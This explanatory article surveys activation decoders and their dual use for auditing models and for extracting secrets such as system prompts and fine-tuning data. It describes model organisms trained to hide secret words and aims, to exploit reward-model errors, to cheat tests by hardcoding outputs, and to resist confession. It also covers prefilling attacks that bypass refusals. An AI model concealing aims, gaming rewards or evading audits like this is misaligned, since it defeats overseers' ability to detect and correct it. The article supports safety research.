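# Reading the hidden states of language models: a tool for safety audits and for extracting secrets

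## Hidden states and the methods that read them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes each continuation using long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, that people can't interpret just by looking at them. For about a decade, researchers have built tools, called activation decoders, that turn these numbers into information people can use. Safety researchers want these tools because a model's replies do not always reveal what information it contains, which instructions it follows or what goals it has learned. But someone could also use them to get information they have no right to, such as a user's text, a company's confidential instructions or knowledge the model withholds.

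A small experiment in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same reading of hidden states could serve an auditor who suspects that a model is concealing something or a thief who wants the secret. The researchers took Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized model whose weights Google publishes, and fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further on a small set of examples) to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, "gold", but never says it. Asked for a clue, the model replied that the word is both a metal and a colour and that people once believed it kept alchemists young. In the hidden states at a middle layer, "gold" ranked above every other word, and its translations into several languages appeared further down the list. When a user demands the word outright, the model mostly refuses, and this method becomes much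 less dependable. The secret appeared in the hidden states in only a fraction of such runs, since the model hardly needs the word to refuse.

Activation decoders are dual use, a term in export control and research policy for goods and knowledge that serve both a legitimate purpose and a harmful one. An audit is an authorised investigation of a model's knowledge, goals or capabilities, while extraction means obtaining information or capability that its holder meant to withhold. Both can run the same computation on the same activations. They differ in permission and in what each party already has, and the second difference matters a good deal for judging whether a reading has any value.

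### From text to hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers (a vector) for each. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen of them in a model of Gemma's size. Each layer has two working parts. Attention carries information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can take up something from the noun it stands for. The multi-layer perceptron works on each token separately and often supplies factual knowledge. Both parts add their result to the vector and leave in place what was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set this out as a sum, which in slightly shortened notation reads:

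hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector for a token after layer l, aₗ is what attention adds in that layer and mₗ is what the multi-layer perceptron adds. hₗ therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything added by the layers up to and including l. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, typically a few thousand numbers long. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

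Whatever influences the next word therefore has to pass through hidden states. A model that gives apt hints about gold must carry something that separates gold from silver while it writes the hints, which is why Cywiński and colleagues expected to find the secret in the hidden states. This argument covers only knowledge the model is using, which is why a refusal can leave so little to find. Even when the information is present, it may not be in a form that a given tool can pick out. A hidden state can also contain information on which the model never acts. To establish that the model relies on something, as Barez and colleagues point out, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by strengthening or removing the suspected piece of the hidden state and watching whether the behaviour changes.

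Two hypotheses about the form of this information guide most of the tools. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible hidden states, so adding a multiple of that direction to a hidden state makes the concept more present, and measuring how far the state points along it shows how present the concept is. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more concepts than a hidden state has numbers by having concepts share those numbers, so a single number seldom has a meaning of its own. Neither hypothesis is proven, and some known representations are not linear, but the hypotheses work often enough that simple mathematics can accomplish a lot.

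### Four kinds of activation decoder

A probe is the simplest. It is a small classifier that predicts one property from a hidden state, usually in the form

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), squeezes whatever comes out into a probability between 0 and 1. To build a probe for, say, whether a model takes its user to be a woman, a researcher collects hidden states from conversations in which the answer is known and adjusts w and b until the predictions fit. After that each reading costs next to nothing. The weakness is that a probe answers only the question somebody thought to ask and had labelled examples for. A high score also shows only that the property is predictable from the hidden state,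 which falls short of showing that the model uses it.

The logit lens needs no training. A model already has a table W, with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, which it uses at the very end to turn a hidden state into next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same table early, to a hidden state from a middle layer:

p = softmax(W·h)

W·h gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In a simplified, invented example, the hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands, h = (2, 1), and the vocabulary has three words.

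| Word (invented) | Vector | Score | e to the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gold | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5×2 + 0.5×1 = 3.5 | 33.1 | 0.77 |
| the | (1, 0) | 1×2 + 0×1 = 2 | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| tree | (0, 1) | 0×2 + 1×1 = 1 | 2.7 | 0.06 |

At this layer the model leans towards "gold". Later layers can still add something to h that lowers the score of "gold" and keeps the word out of the reply. (Real models also rescale h before computing the scores.) *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier guessing game in which the secret word was "smile". Its probability peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. The peaks often fell on tokens that were easy to predict from the preceding text, such as "a" or "the". Real lists are messier than the invented one. On the list for the "gold"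 model, spellings of "sorry" took second, third and fourth place, and somebody has to decide which entries count. The method also reads only single tokens, so it suits a one-word secret much better than an intention or a plan.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from superposition. It is a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a weighted sum of fixed directions, called features:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

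Training rewards the network for rebuilding h accurately while keeping almost all the weights a at zero, so that only a few features are active at a time. The SAE that Cywiński and colleagues used for "smile" had about 16,000 features for a single layer, and one of them, corresponding to the secret word, was strongly active across several tokens of the hints. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, by finding the tokens whose vectors lie closest to it, or by having a language model write a description. For the "gold" model, the third description on the list was "references to valuable materials, particularly gold", after one about artificial intelligence and another about computer code. Unlike a probe, an SAE can find things researchers weren't looking for. But it can only detect features that it learned in training, and Barez and colleagues warn that many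 extracted features may play no causal role in the model or may be illusory.

The fourth kind of method, the activation-to-text decoder, produces sentences instead of lists. It is a second language model that receives hidden states from the first, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them in plain language. In versions without training, such as Patchscopes, a researcher writes a prompt for the second model, inserts a hidden state from the target into it and lets the second model continue the text. Trained versions do better. An activation oracle, for instance, is trained on questions and answers about hidden states, on yes-or-no classification tasks and on predicting the text just before or after the tokens whose hidden states it receives. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved this training in *Building Better Activation Oracles* and made the answers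 substantially less vague, but they report that the decoder still frequently invents things. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders belong to the same family.

The decoder can be a different and smaller model than its target, although this has only recently begun to work well. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder built on Mistral's Ministral 8B to read Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It answered between none and a fifth of the questions in six categories, while a decoder built on Llama itself answered 41 to 84 per cent. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) placed a purpose-built adapter between the two models, which allowed a decoder with 4 billion parameters to read targets with 8 and 24 billion. Training still required the target's hidden states for more than 165,000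 texts. Anyone building such a tool therefore needs access to the target's internals at some point, or a finished decoder that someone else has released.

### Who can reach hidden states, and what is in them

Black-box access lets someone send text to a model and read its replies. White-box access lets them read, and often change, the model's weights and hidden states. Every activation decoder needs hidden states as input, so black-box access alone is not enough to run one. Almost nobody can run a decoder on a closed model, because outsiders can reach the model only through its provider's interface. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one on an open-weight model, because the weights are available to download.

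| Who | Route to the hidden states | What a reading could add |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Owns and runs the model | Aims and knowledge that the model does not state |
| Host (a company that runs a model for others) | Runs the model on its own machines | Users' text and operators' instructions, if it does not already have them |
| Insider at either company | Uses or oversteps a work account | Any of the above, without permission |
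| Authorised auditor | Permission from the developer | Aims and knowledge that the model does not state |
| Anyone with an open-weight model | Downloads the weights | Facts learned in training, capabilities that the developer tried to withhold |

An extractor might seek four kinds of content: users' text, operators' instructions, facts learned in training, and withheld capabilities. An operator is a company that builds a product on a model, and its instructions, called the system prompt, come before the user's text. Users' text and system prompts enter the hidden states only when the model processes them, so recovering them requires the hidden states from that particular conversation. Downloading an open-weight model does not provide these, because the downloaded copy processes only the conversations its holder starts. Facts learned in training and withheld capabilities are in the weights,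 so anyone who holds the weights can draw them out with their own prompts, as often as they like.

The parties best placed to read other people's text usually need a decoder least, because a host that runs a conversation through a model normally has the text too. Decoding matters more when hidden states are sent or stored without the text, or when someone believes hidden states are safe to share because they are unreadable.

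As recently as 2025, external auditors of unreleased models generally worked with black-box access, despite calls for more, according to Cywiński and colleagues. An auditor examining a closed frontier model could therefore see less of the model's internals than a hobbyist can see of an open-weight model's.

### Two ways a reading misleads

Readers are less likely to question a fluent sentence than a probability, so the output of activation-to-text decoders needs careful checking. One problem is text inversion, in which the decoder reconstructs the text that the target model was processing and answers from the reconstruction. If the target has just read a question about Japan, a decoder that recovers the word "Japan" can output that the hidden state is about the yen, which makes it look as though the decoder found the yen there. An auditor who wrote the question learns nothing from this. The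 auditor needs privileged information, which Li and colleagues define as information that one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

They first compared two decoders with an ordinary copy of the same model that saw only the input text and the question. They used questions from earlier work on decoders, such as which currency a country uses or which constellation a star belongs to. With Llama as both target and decoder, a decoder fine-tuned on questions about hidden states and the text-only model both averaged 64 per cent, while Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent. The questions could be answered equally well without access to the hidden states, and with Ministral the text-only model did better than the better decoder, at 68 per cent to 61.

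Li and colleagues tested whether hidden states hold enough of the text for a decoder to answer questions by reconstructing the input. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild an input from its hidden states at layer 15, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model along with the question. With hidden states for all the tokens, this method matched or beat the trained decoder on four of six categories. With the hidden state of a single token, the reconstruction was poorer, and the method did at least as well as Patchscopes on about half of the categories. These results don't prove that the decoders work by reconstructing the input, but they do mean that a good score on questions of this type cannot rule it out.

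An extractor does not have the text, so a decoder that only reconstructs it gives him what he needs. Zhao and colleagues in effect built a method around this kind of reconstruction, known as inversion. Their decoder receives one hidden state, that of the last token in a passage of up to 64 tokens, and generates a reconstruction of the passage. A separate model, which sees neither the passage nor the hidden state, then answers questions from the reconstruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the small decoder reading Llama scored 0.63 for the gist of a passage and 0.62 for details, against 0.45 and 0.53 for the strongest competing method. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the model that graded the answers had also supplied the reward during training, and over a third of the reconstructions were badly repetitive. Still, the decoder recovered a large share of a short passage's content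 from a single hidden state.

Better questions can make inversion a less likely explanation. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from its hidden states. Switching to these questions produced the largest single gain in their training recipe. They also report a case in which a decoder provided information beyond the text. An activation oracle was asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given the hidden states of the last 50 tokens, it scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than the target model scored on the same question with the full text. With only the final token's hidden state, the oracle scored 1.26. Both of the oracle's scores are low, and the judges are language models whose ratings of open-ended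 answers are noisy. Still, the result is hard to explain if the decoder only ever rereads the input.

The other problem affects both auditors and extractors. A decoder is a language model with its own knowledge, and it may report that knowledge as if it came from the target. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a target model on facts about invented characters, such as their home countries, favourite foods and board games. They then asked two decoders that had not been trained on these characters to read the facts from the target's hidden states. When the names and attributes were both made up, both decoders scored zero in every category. In a milder version, the names were realistic but their attributes had been shuffled, so that a name no longer suggested a country. The decoders' answers then matched the original, stereotypical pairings better than the ones the target had learned.

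The score of zero is ambiguous, because the facts might not have been legible in those hidden states. A probe trained in an enlarged version of the test scored only 18 to 38 per cent, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, so the signal may well have been faint. The reverse test is more informative. The decoder had learned about the invented people and the target had not, so an accurate reading of the target's hidden states would have scored zero. The trained decoder scored between 12 and 45 per cent, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24 and 50. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses from a short list, but a decoder that guesses when a hidden state contains nothing is no more useful to an auditor than one that recites what it learned in training.

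Taking the same readings from a model that cannot have the secret is a simple control that catches part of the problem. Cywiński and colleagues did this in 2025 with logit-lens and SAE readings from the original, unmodified models. These readings did not help their automated auditor, except slightly on a task that the original model could already partly do, so the earlier successes had not come from the tools themselves or from the auditor's guesses. Someone extracting secrets from another party's hidden states can seldom make this comparison.

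Zhao and colleagues first reconstruct the passage as text from the hidden states, then have a second model answer questions from that reconstruction. Suppose the passage reported that Carl Reiner hosted an awards ceremony on 9 March 2002. A decoder may return "an award ceremony was held", which is true but too vague to be useful, or it may confidently name the wrong host. When one model both reads the hidden states and answers, nobody can tell which step introduced the error. With a written reconstruction, a person can check whether the wrong name was already there or the answering model supplied it. The reconstruction may itself contain inventions. On clinical summaries, a type of text absent from its training, the method made up patients' names far less often than decoders that answer directly, but it still made up some.

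Repeating the question and checking whether the answers agree also helps. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle for the secret word in a guessing game like the one with "gold", and a single answer was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they took ten answers for each item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed, the answer was right for 94.3 per cent of the items they kept, which were just under a fifth of the total. This filter removes answers that change from one attempt to the next, but it can't remove a wrong answer that the decoder gives consistently.

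## Experiments with models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can judge whether a decoder has found a model's secret only if they already know the secret, so they plant one. They fine-tune a model to act on some aim or piece of knowledge while denying it, give the model to an auditor who does not know what they planted, and count how often the auditor discovers it. They call these models "model organisms", a term from biology for species that laboratories keep for experiments.

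### The auditing game

Much of this work follows the pattern of a game described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A "red team" at the company trained a model to have a hidden aim. Four "blue teams" of researchers, who knew nothing about the training, then had to discover the aim.

Developers train chatbots partly on scores from a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgements of replies. The red team invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. It used model-written documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these mistakes, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, along with new mistakes that the researchers introduced only during testing. Because the 52 habits have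 nothing in common except high marks from reward models, the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of getting high marks. It freely admitted this aim at first, so the red team also trained it never to give the real reason for its behaviour.

The four blue teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and only three could search a representative sample of the data. After a period of open-ended investigation, every team received one of the 52 habits and had to explain its cause and list the other habits with the same cause. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed. The successful teams found the small set of documents about reward models' mistakes, which let them read the whole list or ask the model for it.

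Several kinds of evidence pointed towards those documents. Some auditors chatted with the model and recorded its odd replies. Others asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the start of the model's answer as if it were already noting what to leave out, it sometimes continued with a remark about not mentioning reward models. The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder and needed one researcher for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched the active features until finding one that responded to documents about reward models' mistakes.

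Anthropic's researchers later found a simpler explanation for this result, which had looked like a direct reading of a concealed aim. They ran an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, over the training data using the same sentence as the query, and it found the documents equally well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so a search could connect them without the model's hidden states.

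The autoencoder did better in a harder case. When the model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe, a search for similar training documents returns only more recipes. The features active while the model writes the recipe include some related to reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the chocolate to appear, which no text search could have established. But the researchers knew the answer when they made this comparison. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick out the relevant features from among those related to cooking.

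Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and adds that a real fault may not come from one small, tidy set of documents. The importance of training data is still the clearest result, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, highlights the same point in its summary of the game. A developer's own auditors can have access to this data, but someone trying to extract a secret from another company's model generally can't.

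### Three smaller secrets

Cywiński and colleagues removed training data from the contest and used a small language model as the auditor instead of human teams. They built three kinds of model, including the one that hints at "gold" without saying the word.

| What the model conceals | Where the secret comes from | Auditor | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | 300 training conversations full of hints, none containing the word | Gemma 3 4B | One |
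| An instruction, such as to reply in Polish | The prompt, where it stands in encoded form | Llama 3.1 8B | Five |
| The user's gender | 500 training questions whose answers fit one gender only | Gemma 3 4B | One, between two options |

The encoding is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The researchers chose Llama 3.1 8B as the auditor for this task because it cannot decode Base64. The auditor was always smaller than the model it examined, which resembles the likely situation of people auditing a frontier model. The auditor was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess from a single exchange.

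The prompts came in two sets. Standard prompts were ordinary requests, and the replies might give the secret away, for example by hinting at a metal that is also a colour. Direct prompts tried to force the model to reveal the secret. The model mostly either revealed it or refused, and a refusal contains no clue.

On the standard prompts, readings from the logit lens and from sparse autoencoders helped the auditor in most settings. Lists of tokens helped more than written descriptions of features, probably because all three secrets are specific and a description such as "references to valuable materials" is broad. Some readings were misleading. For the gender model, one method that compares hidden states with the vectors of individual words sometimes returned words for both sexes. The control readings from the unmodified models also lowered the auditor's score in some cases.

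Black-box methods did best on the direct prompts. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues it. Refusals usually begin in the first few words, so a reply that opens as an admission is likely to continue as one. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message. The model had been fine-tuned to keep the secret in the assistant's replies, and this secrecy did not reliably carry over to text it wrote as the user. Prefilling methods uncovered the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. White-box methods also improved on the auditor's unaided guesses in both settings, but they did worse than prefilling, and much worse on the encoded instruction.

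Almost no method recovered the secret word when the model was asked for it directly. Prefilling failed because the fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that one English word, and when the model refused to answer, its hidden states contained little trace of the word. Prefilling worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. Adding random noise to the hidden states to disrupt the concealment achieved little, although it made some replies incoherent enough to reveal a clue.

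Prefilling requires no access to hidden states, although it requires some control over the text the model continues. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine has that control, but a provider can withhold it by accepting only complete user messages. The variant in which the model writes the user's turn needs more access than a standard chat interface offers. The secrets were also easy enough that, as Cywiński and colleagues concede, a person or a capable model might extract them in a longer conversation. This makes it hard to show that an auditor needs a special tool.

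### What fine-tuning leaves behind

In an earlier draft of the same work, the white-box methods looked much stronger on the secret word. The researchers explain in a correction that they had fine-tuned the word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards their secrets and made the secret word unrealistically easy for the tools to extract. For the published version, the researchers added ten ordinary chat examples for every example that taught the secret.

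Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how large this bias can be. They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text and computed, for each of the first five token positions,

δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

where h is the hidden state at the middle layer. The passages had nothing to do with the subject of the fine-tuning, so one might expect δ to contain little of interest. To interpret it, the researchers converted it into words with Patchscopes and the logit lens. They also added multiples of δ to the model's hidden states while it answered everyday requests, a technique called steering, which pushes the model further in the direction that fine-tuning had already moved it.

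The subject of the training was easy to identify. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When a model trained on false facts about baking was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced text headed "Cake Baking Method". At the most informative position, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant, depending on the type of fine-tuned model.

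The researchers then gave these readings to an investigating agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With the readings and five exchanges with the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of them. It managed 82 per cent with the readings alone, and 39 per cent with 50 exchanges but no readings. It reached the top two grades, which required specifics, for only 30 per cent of the models with the readings and five exchanges, and for 1 per cent with 50 exchanges and no readings. This is the strongest result for white-box reading over black-box questioning in any of these experiments, and it requires both copies of the model.

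The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, a model can improve its predictions by being biased towards cake whatever text it is processing. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of each hidden state that lies along δ with the original model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried. In two of the three, predictions of ordinary text got better, as one would expect if the bias helped with the fine-tuning subject but made predictions of other text worse.

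An auditor could use this method to examine a third party's fine-tuned model without seeing the training data. If somebody had trained it on bad medical advice, the difference between the original and fine-tuned models might reveal the subject before any patient asked a question. The same calculation could expose a firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on internal documents and then releases the result or loses control of it. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments tested the method on confidential data. The original model would be public, and an outsider may not even need the exact version the firm started from. The agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with an earlier version that had no chat training.

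Steered text resembled the training documents mostly in subject, style and format. This falls short of recovering a particular contract or a client's name, but for some firms the subject alone would be sensitive, for example an unannounced merger or a drug in early development.

Mixing in unrelated text removes most of the trace. One unrelated passage for every ten training documents weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the subject. The mixing sometimes made models learn the intended facts less well, most noticeably a small Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers a wide range of subjects, left little or no readable trace, while more realistic training on a single field left weaker but partly detectable traces. A firm could therefore protect its documents with a fairly easy change to its training mix, and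 somebody planting a flaw could hide it from auditors in the same way.

### Activation oracles and what they cost

Each method in this family has to be adapted to the secret it is meant to find. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by training a decoder that accepts any question about any hidden state. This decoder, the oracle, is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights. It was trained on about a million examples of the three kinds of task already described. The questions and answers concern invented conversations in which a system prompt gives the assistant a persona or a constraint. The yes-or-no tasks come from seven existing datasets. The prediction task covers up to 20 tokens at a time, and the number of examples is limited only by the amount of text available.

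The researchers feed in hidden states by way of placeholders. The question to the oracle contains one dummy token for each hidden state, and after the second layer they add the target's hidden state v to the oracle's own hidden state h at that position:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so v is first rescaled to the length of h. In an invented example with two numbers, h = (3, 4) has length 5 and v = (0, 20) has length 20. Rescaling turns v into (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). Without rescaling, the sum would be (3, 24), and v would far outweigh h. Rescaling also lets the oracle accept vectors of very different lengths, including differences between two models.

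Training an oracle took 10 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, for an 8-billion-parameter target, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers have also released trained oracles for the open-weight models they used. Cost would therefore do little to stop anyone who already has a model's weights, whether they want to audit the model or extract its secrets.

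The researchers tested the oracles on the three kinds of secret from Cywiński and colleagues, using the direct prompts and one question per reading. The oracles' training had included hidden states only from the original models, not the fine-tuned ones. The oracles identified the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method, and the encoded instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. They also did better than earlier white-box methods at identifying the user's gender. The scores reflect a little selection, because the researchers wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that worked better on separate validation prompts.

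Going from 4 to 21 per cent is a large relative gain, but the oracle is still wrong about four times in five. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. The exception was evidently the encoded instruction, where 59 per cent is far below what prefilling achieves.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the differences that Minder and colleagues had computed, this time for models whose fine-tuning data was half ordinary chat. The oracle did about as well as the earlier method, and both did only slightly better than black-box questioning. It named the subject of the training but seldom reported that anything was wrong with it. The oracle was more convenient because it didn't need the roughly 100 trial runs that the earlier method took to set the steering strength for each task.

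### Oracles that miss or withhold the answer

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express uncertainty. Critics had reported that oracles scored close to chance on yes-or-no tasks such as detecting sycophancy. In 2026, Bauer and colleagues traced much of this to a tendency to answer "No" regardless of the question. On one sycophancy task, an oracle's written answers were right exactly half the time, but its probabilities contained information that those answers did not show. The probability of "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for a randomly chosen sycophantic case than for a randomly chosen normal case 83 per cent of the time.

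A more troubling fault is that training the oracle on the suspect model itself can make it worse at reading that model's secret. An auditor might train it this way so that it is familiar with the model's hidden states. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained a separate oracle on each version. In the condition where the effect was clearest, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35 per cent for oracles trained on a model hiding that same word.

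A probe could still recover the secret word from the oracle's hidden states, and the logit lens indicated that the oracle suppressed the word before answering. Removing part of the oracle's training from its middle-to-late layers restored some of its lost ability to report the word. An oracle can therefore inherit the model's tendency to withhold the word. The effect was smaller with models that had learned to refuse outright, which were harder for every oracle, and the experiment covers only one base model and single words. Even so, it gives an auditor a good reason to train the oracle on a clean earlier version of the model. A developer always has such a version, but an extractor, or an outside auditor who receives only the finished model, may not.

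### When prompting stops working

Whether prefilling works depends on what the model's training covered. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Anthropic's model on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and trained it more thoroughly against confession. An automated interrogator looked for conversations in which the model admitted its aim, and the researchers trained the model to prefer replies that concealed the aim over replies that confessed it. The model then almost never confessed, even when the interrogator could prefill its replies or already had the list of reward-model mistakes.

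Having the model write the user's messages or continue a third-person description of itself also stopped working. In the original game, these methods had revealed something about reward models in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of attempts, respectively. The replication had not trained the model against either method specifically, so the model's resistance extended beyond its training questions.

The hidden states were still informative. The researchers took a sparse autoencoder that another group had trained on the ordinary Llama model and looked at the 20 most active features. One was active where the model exploited a reward-model mistake, for instance by writing a needless decimal place or recommending a film, and also on the training documents about those mistakes. But the researchers already had the list of mistakes, and the same feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text. They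 ran no auditing game and say that they do not know whether finding the feature would have led an auditor to the aim. The result shows that hidden states can contain traces of an aim even after the model has been trained not to reveal it, but gives little evidence of how often somebody would recognise them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this more broadly on 56 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it, and all were then trained not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had at most one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten predictions and succeeded if any of them was right.

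| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn or continuing raw text, on its own | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the hidden states towards honesty | 22.3% |

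Prefilling alone did not improve results here, because the investigator tended to start the model's replies with words that the model would probably have written anyway. It produced gains once a helper model generated many different openings at a time. Steering towards honesty did harm because it made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

White-box tools helped with the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, while raw text continuation with a helper reached 86.6 per cent. On models with the harsher training, which penalised confessions directly, white-box tools made the investigator slightly less successful on average. When those models had also learned from demonstrations, no tool, not even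 a black-box one, improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

In individual cases, reading the hidden states did change the outcome. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, where features about regulation led the investigator to ask about AI policy. It noticed the scepticism in 14 attempts with an activation oracle and in 15 with prefilling and a helper, so reading the hidden states was not the only method that worked.

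Other readings contained the evidence, but the investigator failed to use it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. For this model, the autoencoder returned features about the format of competition problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for the cheating. A person or a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have done better.

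### One score for the auditor and the extractor

Each of these benchmarks measures the share of attempts in which a guess matches the planted secret. That share is both an auditor's detection rate and the success rate of someone who wants the secret for another purpose. When Karvonen and colleagues raise it from 4 to 21 per cent, they improve the tool for both, and both can use the public models, code and oracles. None of the experiments in this group represents permission or intent, so none could have shown a gain in auditing without the same gain in extraction.

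The score also suits an extractor's situation better than an auditor's. In Cywiński and colleagues' tests, the auditor knew that there was a secret and what kind it was. Someone trying to extract a company's system prompt starts with the same knowledge. A safety auditor usually has to find out whether a model is hiding anything at all, so the rate of false alarms on models that aren't matters as much as the rate of discoveries. The headline success rates are all for models with something to hide. *AuditBench* also allows ten predictions per investigation, with no penalty for wrong ones. Nine wrong answers in ten matter little to an extractor who can check guesses easily, as with a password, but an auditor would have to test all ten before reporting that a model was hiding something.

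Simpler methods limit the value of reading hidden states, both for auditors and for people trying to extract secrets. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also prompt and prefill it, so white-box access is useful only for what it adds to those methods. For someone extracting a secret from an open-weight model, prefilling is the obvious alternative. A developer's auditor can also search the training data, and in Anthropic's game a plain search found the crucial documents as well as the autoencoder did. Reading has the clearest advantage when someone has fine-tuned a model on one narrow subject and the original model is available for comparison, but changing the training mix removes most of that advantage.

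The auditor has a stronger reason than the extractor to keep hidden-state reading in reserve, since an extractor can give up on a well-defended model and look for an easier one. A developer worried about competent concealment has to assume that the model will resist questioning, as the replication did, and a method that fails on well-concealed aims would give false reassurance. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that techniques from the auditing game have since informed audits of production models. These experiments provide no comparable evidence for extraction, because the researchers planted every secret.

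## Anthropic's natural language autoencoders and their public release

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that Anthropic had already used to examine its own models before releasing them. The decoder, which Anthropic made public in May 2026, learns by translating a hidden state into text and the text back into a hidden state, and training rewards it when the result is close to the original. An auditor can read its descriptions without first deciding what to ask, whereas an activation oracle has to be given a question. Anthropic also released the training code and trained decoders for several open-weight models, so anyone who can run those models can use the same kind of tool.

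### A round trip through text

The researchers start with three copies of one language model. The first, the target, stays unchanged and supplies hidden states from a single layer in its middle or later part. The second becomes the verbaliser. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector and insert the hidden state into the prompt in place of a dummy token. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs. The third copy, cut off at the layer the hidden state came from, becomes the reconstructor. It receives only the paragraphs and outputs a vector of the same length as the hidden state.

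Training reduces the average error of the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

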